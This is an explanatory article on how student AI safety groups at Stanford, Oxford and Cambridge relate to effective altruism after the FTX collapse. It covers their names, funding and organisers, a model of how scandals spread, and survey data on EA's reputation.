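# Student AI safety groups and the effective altruism brand after FTX

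## What happened at FTX, and how were student AI safety groups tied to effective altruism?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and then acts on the answer. It took shape in Oxford around 2010. Its members donate to and build careers in a few causes: health in poor countries, the welfare of farm animals, and the prevention of catastrophes that could wipe out humanity or permanently cripple it. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, credits the movement with saving about 340,000 lives, mostly of young children, through GiveWell, an organisation that looks for the most cost-effective charities.

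AI safety is the effort to reduce serious risks from advanced artificial intelligence. People in and around effective altruism (EA) took it up early and for years made up much of the field. A student AI safety group is a university group that works to reduce those risks, whatever its members' wider moral views. Many of these groups grew out of an EA group on the same campus.

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the best-known donor to effective altruism (EA), and the EA name became a possible liability for anyone who used it. Organisers, funders and critics have since argued about whether AI safety groups should be separate from EA. Some organisers had planned or begun to separate their groups before FTX failed, and some of their reasons were unrelated to reputation.

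### The EA student group

EA student groups recruit and support people through EA ideas as a whole, which the movement calls community building. A former president of the Columbia University group gave a detailed and hostile account of this work in *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, a 2023 post on the EA Forum, the website where most of the debate about separation took place.

New members start with an introductory reading course, which groups call a fellowship. Columbia's version began with how much good one person can do, followed by the large differences between charities and the suffering of animals. The fourth week covered threats to human survival. The fifth introduced longtermism, the view that the interests of future people should weigh heavily in what we do now, and the sixth was about AI. After a week for the students' own opinions, the course ended with encouragement to go to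 an EA conference or a retreat.

The former president thinks this sequence filters students. Those who liked the early weeks but doubted the later ones tended to conclude that EA had no place for them, while those who accepted the weeks on survival, longtermism and AI stayed and became the next organisers. In the last session of a course he led, he asked five students which problem was most pressing. Two said global health, one said climate change, and two said AI safety, though neither of these two had any background in AI. He steered the two who chose AI safety towards conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and did not follow up with the other three.

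Retreats influenced him more than the course did. About three months after joining, he flew to San Francisco for a conference and then a retreat for longtermist organisers, where almost everyone he met told him that AI safety mattered most, and he went home believing it. He now blames the setting, where participants hear confident claims about unfamiliar subjects for days, have no time to read the counterarguments, and risk their standing if they disagree.

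He also objected to his pay. Most student clubs run on volunteers, but EA funders paid organisers like him, and he calls the amount he received outrageous. He writes that the money did not make him take the job more seriously, and that he expected a hostile article if the campus newspaper found out about it. He proposed paying only students who needed the money, or cutting the rate to something like $15 an hour.

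This is one person's testimony, drawn from one campus and from conversations with organisers at other selective American universities. He admits to exaggerating the course for effect. He also suspects that he overrates the influence of course leaders, since the students who became most involved may already have leaned towards EA's outlook. Whether through persuasion or self-selection, a group that set out to teach students to compare causes ended up supplying people to one of them. A sympathetic commenter on the post adds that organisers have an incentive to do this, because they can easily count new AI safety researchers but not people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions.

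FTX is not among his reasons for leaving. He had heard a campus rumour that the group was a cult before he joined it. Judging by the date of the conference he attended, he joined some months before FTX failed.

The alternative to community building is field-building, which means recruiting and training people for one field, here AI safety. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy organisation, lists workshops, competitions, fellowships and online resources in its *Field Building Projects*, and says one aim is to lower the barriers to entry. A student can take part in all of these without any cause prioritisation, EA's term for comparing problems, such as AI and malaria, to decide which most deserve effort.

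### The collapse of FTX

Customers used FTX to trade cryptocurrencies and borrow against them. Bankman-Fried ran it from its founding in 2019 and also controlled Alameda Research, a trading firm that was FTX's largest customer. According to the trial evidence summarised by the appeal judge Parker (2026) in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, FTX's software gave Alameda special privileges to withdraw without limit, backed by a $65 billion line of credit, and some of the money that customers thought they had deposited with FTX went into Alameda's bank account.

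Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply in 2022. Alameda's net assets dropped from more than $40 billion in late 2021 to about $10 billion by June 2022, and its lenders began to recall their loans. Caroline Ellison, who then headed Alameda, testified that Bankman-Fried directed her to repay the lenders with FTX customers' money. On 2 November a cryptocurrency news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them all. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Customers' money had also gone into political donations, property and unrelated investments.

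In 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, sentenced him in 2024 to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. Kaplan denied him a new trial in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026).

Bankman-Fried argued on appeal that his investments were sound and that customers would eventually have got their money back. The appeals court rejected this on 12 June 2026. Parker wrote that the fraud was complete as soon as the customers' money moved to Alameda, even if Bankman-Fried sincerely meant to return it. In September he asked the Supreme Court to take the case (Law360, *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*), and no ruling had appeared by early December. He had also applied for a presidential pardon in the week of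 the June decision (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*, 2026). President Trump had publicly declined his earlier requests, and his projected release date is 2044 (Protos, *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal*). Four years after FTX collapsed, no court decision has weakened the association between Bankman-Fried and groups that share the effective altruism label.

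Bankman-Fried had largely created that association himself, and EA's leaders had welcomed it. As a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he met William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, and took up "earning to give", seeking a high income in order to donate most of it. He worked briefly in 2017 at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports EA groups and runs the movement's conferences, and he later told interviewers that he had gone into finance and cryptocurrency in order to give. At the trial, Ellison testified that he called himself a utilitarian, someone who judges acts by their consequences, and that he thought rules against lying and stealing had no place in utilitarianism. Her testimony made it harder for EA to treat the fraud as unconnected to its ideas, though most EA writers reject his reading of utilitarianism. The law firm Mintz later investigated Effective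 Ventures, the charity that housed CEA, and found no evidence that anyone there had known of the fraud.

Bankman-Fried's money reached EA and AI safety mainly through the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 to support work on humanity's long-term prospects. AI was one of its main focus areas. By September the fund had committed about $160 million. Its entire staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised.

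The collapse could therefore hurt a student group by taking away its money or by damaging its name. If a group reorganised in early 2023, we can't infer the reason from the date alone, because the group may have lost a grant, its name may have become awkward, or its organisers may have been planning the change for a year.

### Later controversies

More trouble followed in early 2023. In January Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher whose work shaped EA's interest in AI, apologised for a 1990s email in which he used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Many EA members thought the apology inadequate. In February *Time* magazine published women's accounts of sexual harassment and abuse in EA circles, and a board member of Effective Ventures resigned over his own conduct.

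In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Two of the directors who voted to remove him had ties to EA, and some commentators blamed the movement for the crisis. This was the first of the controversies to involve AI safety directly, because critics saw his firing as a sign of how people who shared EA's worries would run an AI company.

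By the autumn of 2026, AI had become the main ground for attacking EA. In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration had attacked EA for promoting AI "doom"; critics of the administration called this a distraction from growing public concern about AI. In October the *Stanford Review*, a student newspaper, published *INVESTIGATION*, in which Wang (2026) alleged that Silicon Valley's effective altruists had planned a campaign to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown of AI. Wang described a network of political action committees, philanthropic organisations, research non-profits and advocacy groups. The article affects student organisers more directly than the administration's remarks, since the newspaper's readers are the students a campus group hopes to recruit.

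In November the news agency AFP reported accusations that effective altruism (EA) is cult-like and alarmist, in a story eNCA ran as *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). AFP describes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as a key figure in EA's early days who now denies any link to it. Ten days later, Williams (2026) made a contrasting criticism in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, arguing that the movement has grown too close to AI companies to help stop them and that humanists should take the lead instead.

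An AI safety group could hope to escape association with the scandals of 2022 and 2023 by choosing another name, because the fraud and harassment were the conduct of particular people in EA. A different name offers less protection from the administration's attacks, which target the warning that AI is dangerous, because the group will keep giving that warning whatever it is called. The association now also does some harm to EA. Olvera complains that a movement that paid for bednets has become known for saying that AI will kill everyone, a view that many of its members do not hold, including some who work in AI safety.

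### Four kinds of tie

A student AI safety group can be tied to EA through its name, legal organisation, people or funding. It can cut one of these ties and keep the rest, so saying that a group "separated from EA" means little without specifying which ties it cut.

The name is the easiest thing to change. The Virginia AI Security Initiative at the University of Virginia describes itself as a community dedicated to mitigating the risks of advanced AI, and offers introductory fellowships in AI safety and AI policy. Neither the name nor that description mentions EA, so a first-year student who came across the group at a club fair would have no reason to think of FTX. The student would also not learn from them who runs or funds the group.

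Student AI safety groups differ in who is legally responsible for them. A group may be a project of the campus EA society, using that society's bank account and university registration, or it may register as a separate society. A larger charity outside the university may hold its money or employ its staff. Projects that share a legal structure share liability as well as reputation. In 2023, Effective Ventures, then the legal home of several EA projects with separate names and work, agreed to pay the FTX bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

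Shared organisers and members are a looser tie, and probably the hardest to cut. If an AI safety group draws its organisers from the EA committee and its members from the EA reading course, the two groups will share friends, habits and assumptions even if they have separate constitutions. An organiser who wanted to end that overlap would have to recruit elsewhere, such as among computer science or public policy students, and might lose the volunteers who care most.

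Funding is the tie to EA that outsiders on campus are least likely to see. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the largest funder of both EA and AI safety student groups. A group can change its name, register independently and recruit members who have never heard of EA, and still get its money from the same source. Many groups that never mention EA have grants that trace back to it. Kairos, which now provides most of the practical support for university AI safety groups, began inside CEA.

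## Did the FTX collapse cause the separate groups at Stanford, Oxford and Cambridge?

FTX's collapse did not cause these groups to form, because all three existed before it. Students at Oxford started theirs in January 2022, EA organisers at Stanford decided to start one that spring, and the Cambridge group dates its founding to September 2022, two months before the bankruptcy. The collapse could still have affected what the groups did later, including how closely they worked with their campus EA societies.

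The groups at Stanford, Oxford and Cambridge were part of a wider trend. According to Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), a reprint of a July 2023 Washington Post report, AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 American and European campuses in the previous year and a half. The trend therefore began around the start of 2022, when FTX was still thriving. ChatGPT came out in the same month that FTX failed, so it is an obvious alternative explanation for any growth in these groups during 2023.

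### Stanford

Over the 2021–22 academic year, Stanford Effective Altruism, the campus EA group, spent more and more of its time on AI. It invited AI speakers to its open Monday dinners, held retreats on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), and ran an alignment reading group in the spring. Gabriel Mukobi, a student who helped set up the separate group, explained the decision in a plan he posted on the EA Forum in summer 2022.

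The dinners had attracted students the organisers had never met, who came because an email advertised a talk on AI. Some of them already knew about the introductory EA course and had decided not to apply. Members of the EA group who had come to believe that AI was the most pressing problem felt they lacked the skills or openings to work on it. Other members complained that the group sometimes seemed to be only about AI, with no space for other causes.

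The organisers therefore decided to move most of the AI activities into a new group, Stanford AI Alignment. The EA group could then focus on cause prioritisation, and the new group could approach students "without the direct EA association". Mukobi argued that alignment work does not require an EA mindset and that some suitable students "might be turned off by certain aspects" of EA, though he did not specify which. He credited much of the plan to organisers at Georgia Tech and Harvard, who were already testing similar ideas.

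Organisers at Stanford thus saw the EA name as an obstacle to recruitment at least six months before the scandal. The problem they described was mostly that students who wanted to hear about AI would not necessarily sign up for a course on how to do the most good.

Mukobi did consider reputation in his plan, but in other ways. He worried that a new student group would lack the standing to deal with academics and professional organisations. He proposed making it part of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a faculty-led programme on threats to human survival, or even of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, a research group, "in order to inherit some of their reputations and connections". He also wrote of "reputational hazards". The Washington Post's reporter later quoted that phrase and then listed EA among the hazards, but Mukobi was writing about people who thought alignment was not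 worth working on. He proposed to avoid targeted outreach to sceptical professors until the group was better established.

He planned for the new group to keep its ties to EA. Students who finished the introductory EA course and were interested in AI would join the new group, and EA groups could take over some of its work. He expected the costs to be within the range of an ordinary grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for EA projects. He advised newer communities against copying the plan unless they had an established EA group or at least four part-time organisers.

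In September 2022, two months before FTX collapsed, Mukobi advertised the group's first seminar to Stanford's student mailing lists without mentioning EA or longtermism. This followed the approach the organisers had settled on in the spring. The Anchorage Daily News article describes the email just after recounting Bankman-Fried's fall, so a reader could easily mistake the omission for a response to FTX.

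The group did respond to one EA scandal. After Nick Bostrom's racist email surfaced, it stopped giving away copies of *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on the dangers of AI. Mukobi regarded the email as Bostrom's failure, not the movement's. The newspaper reported no comparable step over FTX. In June 2023 Mukobi added a note to his original plan saying that the group had "diverged significantly" from parts of it. The note didn't give details, so we can't rule out that FTX influenced some of the changes.

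By then the Existential Risks Initiative was sponsoring the group, which gave it some of the standing it wanted. The group was still within EA's funding network. Open Philanthropy had given the two professors behind the initiative more than $1.5 million to launch it, and supported the student group as well. The article also reported that Open Philanthropy's fellowship could pay a student leader as much as $80,000 a year. An Open Philanthropy employee replied on the EA Forum that this applied to someone taking a year out to organise full-time in an expensive city, and that most grants were far smaller. As a typical example, the employee cited one American group's budget of about $7,500, mostly for food, books and an annual retreat.

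In 2026 Stanford AI Alignment still does not mention EA in its name, and Stanford EA runs its own reading groups and career programmes. The people in the two groups remain loosely connected. Stanford Effective Altruism tells prospective members that it "sometimes" collaborates with the alignment group on events, and the EA Forum still lists Stanford AI Alignment among its university groups. It is unclear who funds the alignment group now. The Existential Risks Initiative is also linked to the Stanford Center for AI Safety, the other centre whose standing Mukobi hoped to benefit from. Steve Luby, the initiative's co-director, is listed among the faculty in the centre's *Executive Overview* of February 2026.

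### Oxford

Oxford's first AI safety group started inside OxAI, the university's AI society, rather than splitting from an EA group. Its founders described their first months in *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group*, a post on the EA Forum. They wrote that they had started "in January" without giving the year, but a digest of forum posts from 19–25 September 2022 links to the post, so the launch was in January 2022.

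The founders reported that launching within an AI group had worked well. Publicity aimed at people interested in AI reached a much larger technical audience than earlier publicity aimed at those interested in EA or longtermism, and the founders found it surprisingly easy to interest students without appealing to EA or longtermism. Their nine speaker events drew 24 to 73 people each, and on average 69% of attendees had a STEM background. Another 65 people signed up for a reading course on AI safety. At least two students who had never come across AI safety or EA before that spring went on to a summer machine-learning course run by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

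These figures show that a group could recruit under an AI label in 2022. They are weaker evidence that the label was the reason, because the founders published no attendance figures for their earlier EA outreach and had no EA launch in the same term for comparison. The founders also conceded that advertising to people "interested in AI" had narrowed the range of views among attendees. They later added a notice that they no longer endorsed everything in the post and had significantly changed their objectives and thinking, and they made the longer document it was based on private. Since they did not specify what they had changed their minds about, organisers elsewhere should be cautious about treating the post as a recommendation.

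The group was more closely tied to EA in its funding than in its publicity. Open Philanthropy gave Catherine Brewer £10,540 to support the new group, then called OxAI Safety Hub, and filed the grant under "growing and empowering the EA community". The founders' contact address belonged to AI Safety Hub, a separate organisation set up to build the field. Open Philanthropy had paid $203,959 towards AI Safety Hub's start-up costs and contractors. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Hub Safety Labs* dates that support to September 2022 and records a further £37,359 for a programme matching students with research mentors.

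A second separation came in summer 2024, when OxAI's safety and governance team left the society and became the Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI). The organisers explained on OAISI's website that they thought Oxford, and its undergraduates in particular, needed an organisation devoted to AI safety research and education, and that many capable people there had not yet encountered the field or were not working in it. They mentioned neither EA nor FTX. Avoiding the EA name is also an unlikely motive, because the team was leaving an AI society that had never used it.

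OAISI is now independent of both OxAI and the campus EA group, but it is still tied to the EA movement through people and money. On its *Current members* page, one committee member recalls discovering AI safety through the EA community at another university. On a newer committee page from early 2026, a member invites conversation from people with "an EA, policy or less technical background", treating EA as one of several ordinary routes into the subject.

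Former organisers have also moved into the institutions that support these groups. Catherine Brewer joined Open Philanthropy's AI governance team in July 2024 (Open Philanthropy, *Catherine Brewer*). James Lester, a former president of the Cambridge EA group who also studied at Oxford, helped organise both EA and AI safety groups as a student and now works on university groups at the Centre for Effective Altruism.

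Good Ventures, which funds much of Open Philanthropy's giving, lists two grants totalling £23,575 for the Oxford AI Safety Initiative's use of a shared office. *Oxford AI Safety Initiative*, an entry in Longterm Wiki's grants database, dates them to January 2025. Good Ventures updated the amount that September, so the funding tie was still active almost three years after FTX failed.

### Cambridge

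The Cambridge organisers explained the least about why they wanted a separate group. Erlebach (2023), the only full-time organiser of the Cambridge AI Safety Hub until summer 2023, wrote in a post seeking her successor that the group was founded in September 2022. She listed its reading courses, supervised research projects and two machine-learning bootcamps, and directed applicants to an Open Philanthropy fellowship for their pay. She did not discuss FTX or describe a split from the EA society.

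In March 2023, when the Hub was six months old, Open Philanthropy granted Cambridge Effective Altruism £21,200 for Cambridge AI Safety Labs, a programme that paired students with experienced research supervisors. An AI safety programme was therefore still receiving its money through an EA organisation four months after the collapse, which is hard to reconcile with a rush to drop the EA name. The arrangement may simply have been convenient, since the Hub had one full-time organiser and the EA group was already set up to receive grants.

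Open Philanthropy later funded the Hub directly. It first published a figure of £164,884 for the Hub's operating costs. By May 2025 the amount had risen to £298,384 to cover events, fellowships, retreats and salaries, according to Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge AI Safety Hub*. This appears to be an increase to the same grant, with the later sum including the earlier one.

The change of recipient is the closest any group at the three universities came to separating from EA after FTX collapsed. It happened while the Hub was growing from one organiser to several staff, and an organisation of that size would usually want its own budget whatever had happened to EA's reputation. No organiser has publicly given a reason for the change.

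The Hub also moved under a larger organisation. By July 2025 the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (2025) described itself in a job advertisement as "housed under Meridian Cambridge". Meridian runs a shared workspace in the city centre for more than 100 people working on AI safety, biosecurity and related problems. Open Philanthropy's *Meridian* (2024) records a three-year grant of £717,807, awarded in September 2024, which should last into 2027.

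Meridian's name does not refer to EA either, but Meridian has had ties to EA Cambridge. An older EA Cambridge page, *Our Committee*, describes the director of the Meridian Office as a former community manager of the EA group who still helped with its activities. The committee used the office for events and co-working, and acknowledged financial support from Open Philanthropy.

Some of this overlap continues. Effective Altruism Cambridge remains a separate student society, and its introductory course includes a week on AI called "Smarter than Us". It scheduled weekly co-working sessions in the Meridian space from October 2025, and Meridian's events calendar listed one of its socials that autumn. The students' union lists the Cambridge AI Safety Hub separately, with a description that does not mention EA. The Hub therefore no longer shares a name or organisation with the EA society, but members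 of both groups still use the same building and the Hub still depends on EA's largest funder.

### Whether any organiser blamed FTX

No organiser at Stanford, Oxford or Cambridge appears to have publicly named FTX as a reason for renaming or splitting a group, and no such statement has come to light from another university. The closest is in *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an EA Forum post about the movement's turn towards AI careers. *The soul of EA is in trouble* mentions "wanting to cut ties with the past after FTX" as one possible motive for that turn. It also considers the possibility that EA programmes had always measured their success largely by how many people moved into AI, and were now being more honest about it. This is a commentator's suggestion about EA programmes in general, not a student organiser's account of their own decision.

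The absence of such statements is only weak evidence about what happened after November 2022, because an organiser who wanted students to forget the connection with Bankman-Fried would have had little reason to mention it in a recruitment post. The explanations from Stanford and Oxford in 2022 deserve more weight, because they were written before there was an FTX scandal to avoid, and the problems they described were enough to justify separate groups. FTX may have given organisers another reason to keep the groups apart, but they had already separated them before the collapse.

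Open Philanthropy also changed how it labelled its grants. It had filed the early Oxford grant under growing the EA community, but it filed the March 2023 grant to Cambridge under growing "the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction", and the later grants to the Hub, Meridian and the Oxford initiative under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Open Philanthropy gives no reason on the grant pages for dropping the EA name, and it continued to fund much the same kind of work.

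## How does a scandal spread to a student group, and how much damage did FTX do?

A scandal in EA harms a student AI safety group only if people connect the two. If they do, the group may find it harder to recruit members, raise money or get people to consider its ideas. In July 2023, two writers published a simple mathematical model of this kind of harm on the EA Forum. They used it to study whether EA could grow so large that the harm from additional scandals would outweigh the work of additional members, but the model is also useful for thinking about separating student groups from EA.

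### A model of scandals

In the model, a group of N people has a yearly impact of

N × U × log N × K^f(N)

U is the impact one person would have in a year without scandals. Log N is a bonus for size, because members of a larger group can help one another and more outsiders recognise its name. K is the share of impact left after one scandal, so K = 0.9 means each scandal removes a tenth of the group's impact. The exponent f(N) is the number of scandals a group of size N can expect in a year.

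Whether growth eventually does harm depends on how fast scandals multiply as a group grows. If their number grows no faster than the logarithm of the group's size, and each one is fairly mild, growth is always worthwhile. If it grows faster, there is a size beyond which each new member does more harm than good. The paper argues that slow growth in scandals is plausible, since wrongdoing usually makes the news only when someone prominent is involved, and a group that doubles in size does not double its number of prominent people. The inputs it treats as most realistic favour a larger EA, though it warns that small changes to them give very different answers.

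They did not cover what happens when a group splits in two. The figures below only illustrate that case, and are calculated with natural logarithms and U = 1.

| | K = 0.9 | K = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One group of 1,000 with two scandals | 5,595 | 4,421 |
| Two groups of 500 with one scandal each, and each scandal hurts one group | 5,593 | 4,972 |
| Two groups of 500 with one scandal each, and each scandal hurts both groups | 5,034 | 3,977 |

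Splitting a group in two reduces total impact by about 10%, because each half gets a smaller bonus for size, but it lets each half escape the other's scandal. If a scandal reduces impact by 10%, the gain and the loss almost exactly cancel out. If it reduces impact by 20% (K = 0.8), the split comes out about 12% ahead when scandals stay contained, and it stays ahead as long as the chance of a scandal spreading to the other half is below about 55%. If outsiders blame both halves for every scandal, the split loses 10% however bad the scandals are.

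Few scandals may be severe enough for the split in the table to break even, which requires a scandal to reduce the effectiveness of people in EA by about 10%. According to the model's write-up, FTX probably reduced it by more than 5%, but even *Time*'s report on sexual harassment probably did not.

The table also assumes that both groups have scandals equally often, but the scandals of 2022 and 2023 came from EA. Suppose the EA group has both scandals and K = 0.9. If outsiders blame only EA, the AI safety group scores 3,107, compared with 2,798 for its half of an undivided group. The EA group's score falls from 2,798 to 2,517. Organisers of the two groups could therefore disagree about separation even if they agreed on all the numbers.

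Commenters on the model doubted its bonus for size. One pointed out that ten people take longer than three to agree on a restaurant, and guessed that ten times the resources would bring only about three times the impact. If large groups have no such advantage, splitting them loses little impact. Another commenter thought that a bad scandal would do damage for much longer than a year, which strengthens the case for containing it. Two separate groups can also keep part of the bonus by helping each other, as the groups at Stanford sometimes do.

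### The Washington Post report on Stanford

In July 2023, the *Washington Post* connected Stanford AI Alignment to EA, despite the group's separate name, by tracing its organiser, Gabriel Mukobi, and its money to the movement. The report named Bankman-Fried, "disgraced FTX founder", among the donors who had brought fears about AI into the mainstream. It said Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on training people to work against rogue AI.

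In *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, Lizka (2023) opened an EA Forum discussion of the report, and Aaron Gertler replied there for Open Philanthropy. He accepted the half-billion-dollar figure for eight years of AI spending, if it included a good deal of general EA work, but wrote that less than 5% of it had gone to student groups and courses. That comes to less than $25 million. He also responded to the charge that AI safety distracts from present harms such as biased algorithms, arguing that both problems arise partly because developers struggle to make AI systems behave as intended. He did not dispute that the club had ties to EA or that Open Philanthropy funded student groups.

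Forum readers disagreed about how hostile the article was. Nathan Young found its tone "pretty supportive". Jeff Kaufman pointed to words such as "enthralled" and to the inclusion of the Bostrom affair, which he thought had little to do with the subject.

So the separate name did not stop a national newspaper from associating the group with EA's scandals. But a student deciding whether to join a reading group usually doesn't trace grants or read old forum posts, as a reporter has time to do. The same article reported that 100 students had completed the group's discussion courses and that interest in AI safety was rising on campus, but not how many others stayed away because of EA.

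### What students and members thought

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, tested students' awareness more directly in a campus survey between November 2022 and February 2023, when the FTX story was most prominent in the news. Most respondents had never come across effective altruism. Of the 233 who had, 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what it meant or where they had first heard of it.

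These results appeared in June 2023 in *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a compilation of surveys that also covered student organisers. In May 2023 CEA had asked some of them how worried they were about their group's reputation on campus, and the average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Only two mentioned FTX. Both said they had seen no effect, though one thought this might change in the autumn.

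A commenter objected that the questions to students could easily miss negative opinions of EA. A student who heard of EA in a lecture in 2021, and came to distrust it after the bankruptcy, could answer both questions truthfully without mentioning FTX. The commenter suggested asking students directly whether they had any concerns about EA. The survey also came before Bankman-Fried's trial in autumn 2023, which brought months of fresh publicity. The organisers' answers are similarly limited, because organisers could not report the views of students who had avoided their stall.

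Another commenter asked about machine-learning researchers and people in the San Francisco technology industry, who were more likely than most to know about both EA and FTX. The compilation's author knew of no plans to survey them. This is a serious gap for AI safety groups, which recruit heavily from computer science. The compilation also reported claims that people working in policy had been unusually alarmed by FTX, but it included no data on that group.

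FTX did much more damage among people already in EA. In December 2022, Rethink Priorities found that members' satisfaction with the movement had dropped by 0.5 to 1 point on a ten-point scale, to about 7.5. Of 951 respondents who rated their satisfaction both before and after the collapse, 43% gave a lower score and 4% a higher one. More than 30% had substantially lost trust in EA's public figures or leaders, and 38% were less likely to associate with EA because of the crisis.

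Student organisers come mostly from these committed members, who followed the scandal closely. An organiser who wanted to drop the EA name in 2023 might have been reacting to their own loss of trust, or to what they imagined other students thought, though most of those students had never heard of EA.

### Falling participation in 2023

In October 2023 an EA Forum writer gathered figures on what people had done since the collapse, and these looked worse than the surveys. EA's newsletter had been gaining about 290 subscribers a month before FTX failed, but was now losing about 150 a month. New pledges to Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give a share of their income to effective charities, were down about 70% on the previous year. The number of people donating through EA Funds, which makes grants to EA causes, had grown year on year in every month since 2017. It then fell throughout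 2023, and by September was about 20% lower than a year earlier.

Search data suggested damage to effective altruism's reputation. In early 2022 only one of the 19 searches that Google listed as related to effective altruism was clearly negative. By the summer of 2023 eight were, including "effective altruism cult", and four of those referred directly to FTX or the people who ran it.

The evidence from universities is thinner. About 291 people completed introductory EA courses at Dutch university groups in 2022, and about 212 in 2023, a fall of 27%. Dutch organisers reported far less interest in EA programmes but a lot of interest in AI safety programmes. A first-year EA organiser at another university said that a second student club had pulled out of a joint event after it had begun advertising, citing its members' unspecified concerns about EA. About 200 people had visited the same organiser's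 stall at a clubs fair. Only one had come to attack EA, and that person does not seem to have mentioned FTX.

We can't attribute these declines solely to the damage FTX did to EA's reputation. The collapse also took away money that paid for outreach, so fewer people might have joined even if nobody had thought worse of EA. The Bostrom email and the harassment reports followed within three months. ChatGPT could also have drawn Dutch students towards AI courses without any scandal. The comparison year was unusual too, because publicity for MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* brought a surge of attention in summer 2022.

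Some of the declines may also have started before FTX. Traffic to EA's main introductory web page reached its lowest level since 2017 in the months after FTX, but it may have been falling since February 2022, with a temporary recovery when the book came out. Careers advice was an exception to the general decline. Figures from 80,000 Hours, which helps people find work on the problems EA prioritises, showed no large effect from FTX.

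Separating these causes would require comparing groups that used the EA name with groups that did not, at similar campuses over the same months. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The size and timing of the declines make it likely that FTX contributed, but they do not show how much of the loss came from students who disliked the name.

### Reputation in 2025 and 2026

The newest large survey of EA's reputation found that few American adults know of EA and most who do view it favourably. Rethink Priorities questioned about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. While 12% claimed to have heard of effective altruism, 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a made-up term. Only 1–2% could explain EA well enough to show real awareness. Of these, 65–70% viewed it positively and 20–28% negatively, with no reliable change from the summer of 2024.

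Among people who showed the clearest understanding of EA, those who had heard of FTX liked EA less, rating it 4.4 on average, compared with 5.6 among those who had not. This is the most direct evidence that the scandal damaged EA's name, but the group was only 1–2% of the sample, or about 56 to 112 people. People who follow business news may also have other reasons for disliking EA. Awareness of FTX fell from 19% of adults to 16% in well under a year.

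A national average may understate the problem on the campuses where AI safety groups are strongest. Graduates of elite universities were more likely than other graduates to have heard of EA. A group at Stanford or Oxford therefore recruits from students who are unusually familiar with EA, and who are more likely to connect it with FTX.

CEA reported in February 2026 that the number of people engaging with its programmes rose by 20–25% in 2025, after declining moderately in both 2023 and 2024. At the university groups in its main support programme, attendance at introductory events rose from about 1,000 to about 1,500, but completions of the introductory course rose only from about 650 to about 700. At a smaller set of universities, where CEA was testing more intensive support, completions rose from 113 to 235. The fastest growth came where CEA put in the most effort, so it is better evidence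 of what intensive support can achieve than of whether students still care about FTX.

Stanford's EA group was among those CEA revived that year, according to CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026). The group had evidently faltered sometime after the AI group split off, though CEA does not explain why.

CEA's chief executive writes that public perception of EA seems at least to have "stabilized", but he does not claim credit and suggests that the passage of time may have helped. He also describes damage that surveys of the public would miss. Some potential recruits to CEA's communications team were nervous about EA's reputation, and the team ended 2025 with three people against a target of seven. One candidate had been reluctant to apply for anything that would put EA on her CV. A student choosing between an EA committee and an AI safety committee might have the same worry, since future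 employers will see the name.

Herbert and mariekedev (2026) reported in *EA Netherlands* that completions of the Dutch national organisation's own introductory course also rose, from 36 in 2024 to 87 in 2025. The earlier figures of 291 and 212 counted courses at university groups, so we cannot tell from this rise whether the student groups recovered.

MacAskill has made the most optimistic public case for EA's "post-FTX recovery", which he discussed in *EA, AI, and the End of Work* (Harris, 2026), a podcast episode released on 30 March. He collected figures for the interview and also presented them in a talk at EA's San Francisco conference. He reported that donations to highly effective organisations had risen by about 40% in a year and were approaching $2 billion, that Giving What We Can had gained more than 1,000 new pledges, an increase of 24%, and that CEA's main measures were growing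 10–30% a year.

The 40% was an estimate from incomplete data. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem MCF 2025 memo* (Moore and Hoeijmakers, 2025) put the total for 2024 at about $1.2 billion, so a 40% rise would bring it to about $1.7 billion. Public grant records cannot yet confirm or refute the estimate. *Historical EA funding data* (Jacco, 2025) provides an independent tally, but according to the discussion beneath it, Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of the organization's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks.

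MacAskill's totals are also weak evidence about the EA name. He counts everyone who acts on a certain way of thinking about doing good, whether or not they call themselves effective altruists. The donations pass through a network of more than 70 organisations (Moore, 2026, *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*), and a donor can give to one of them without encountering the label. The totals could therefore keep rising even if every student group dropped the EA name.

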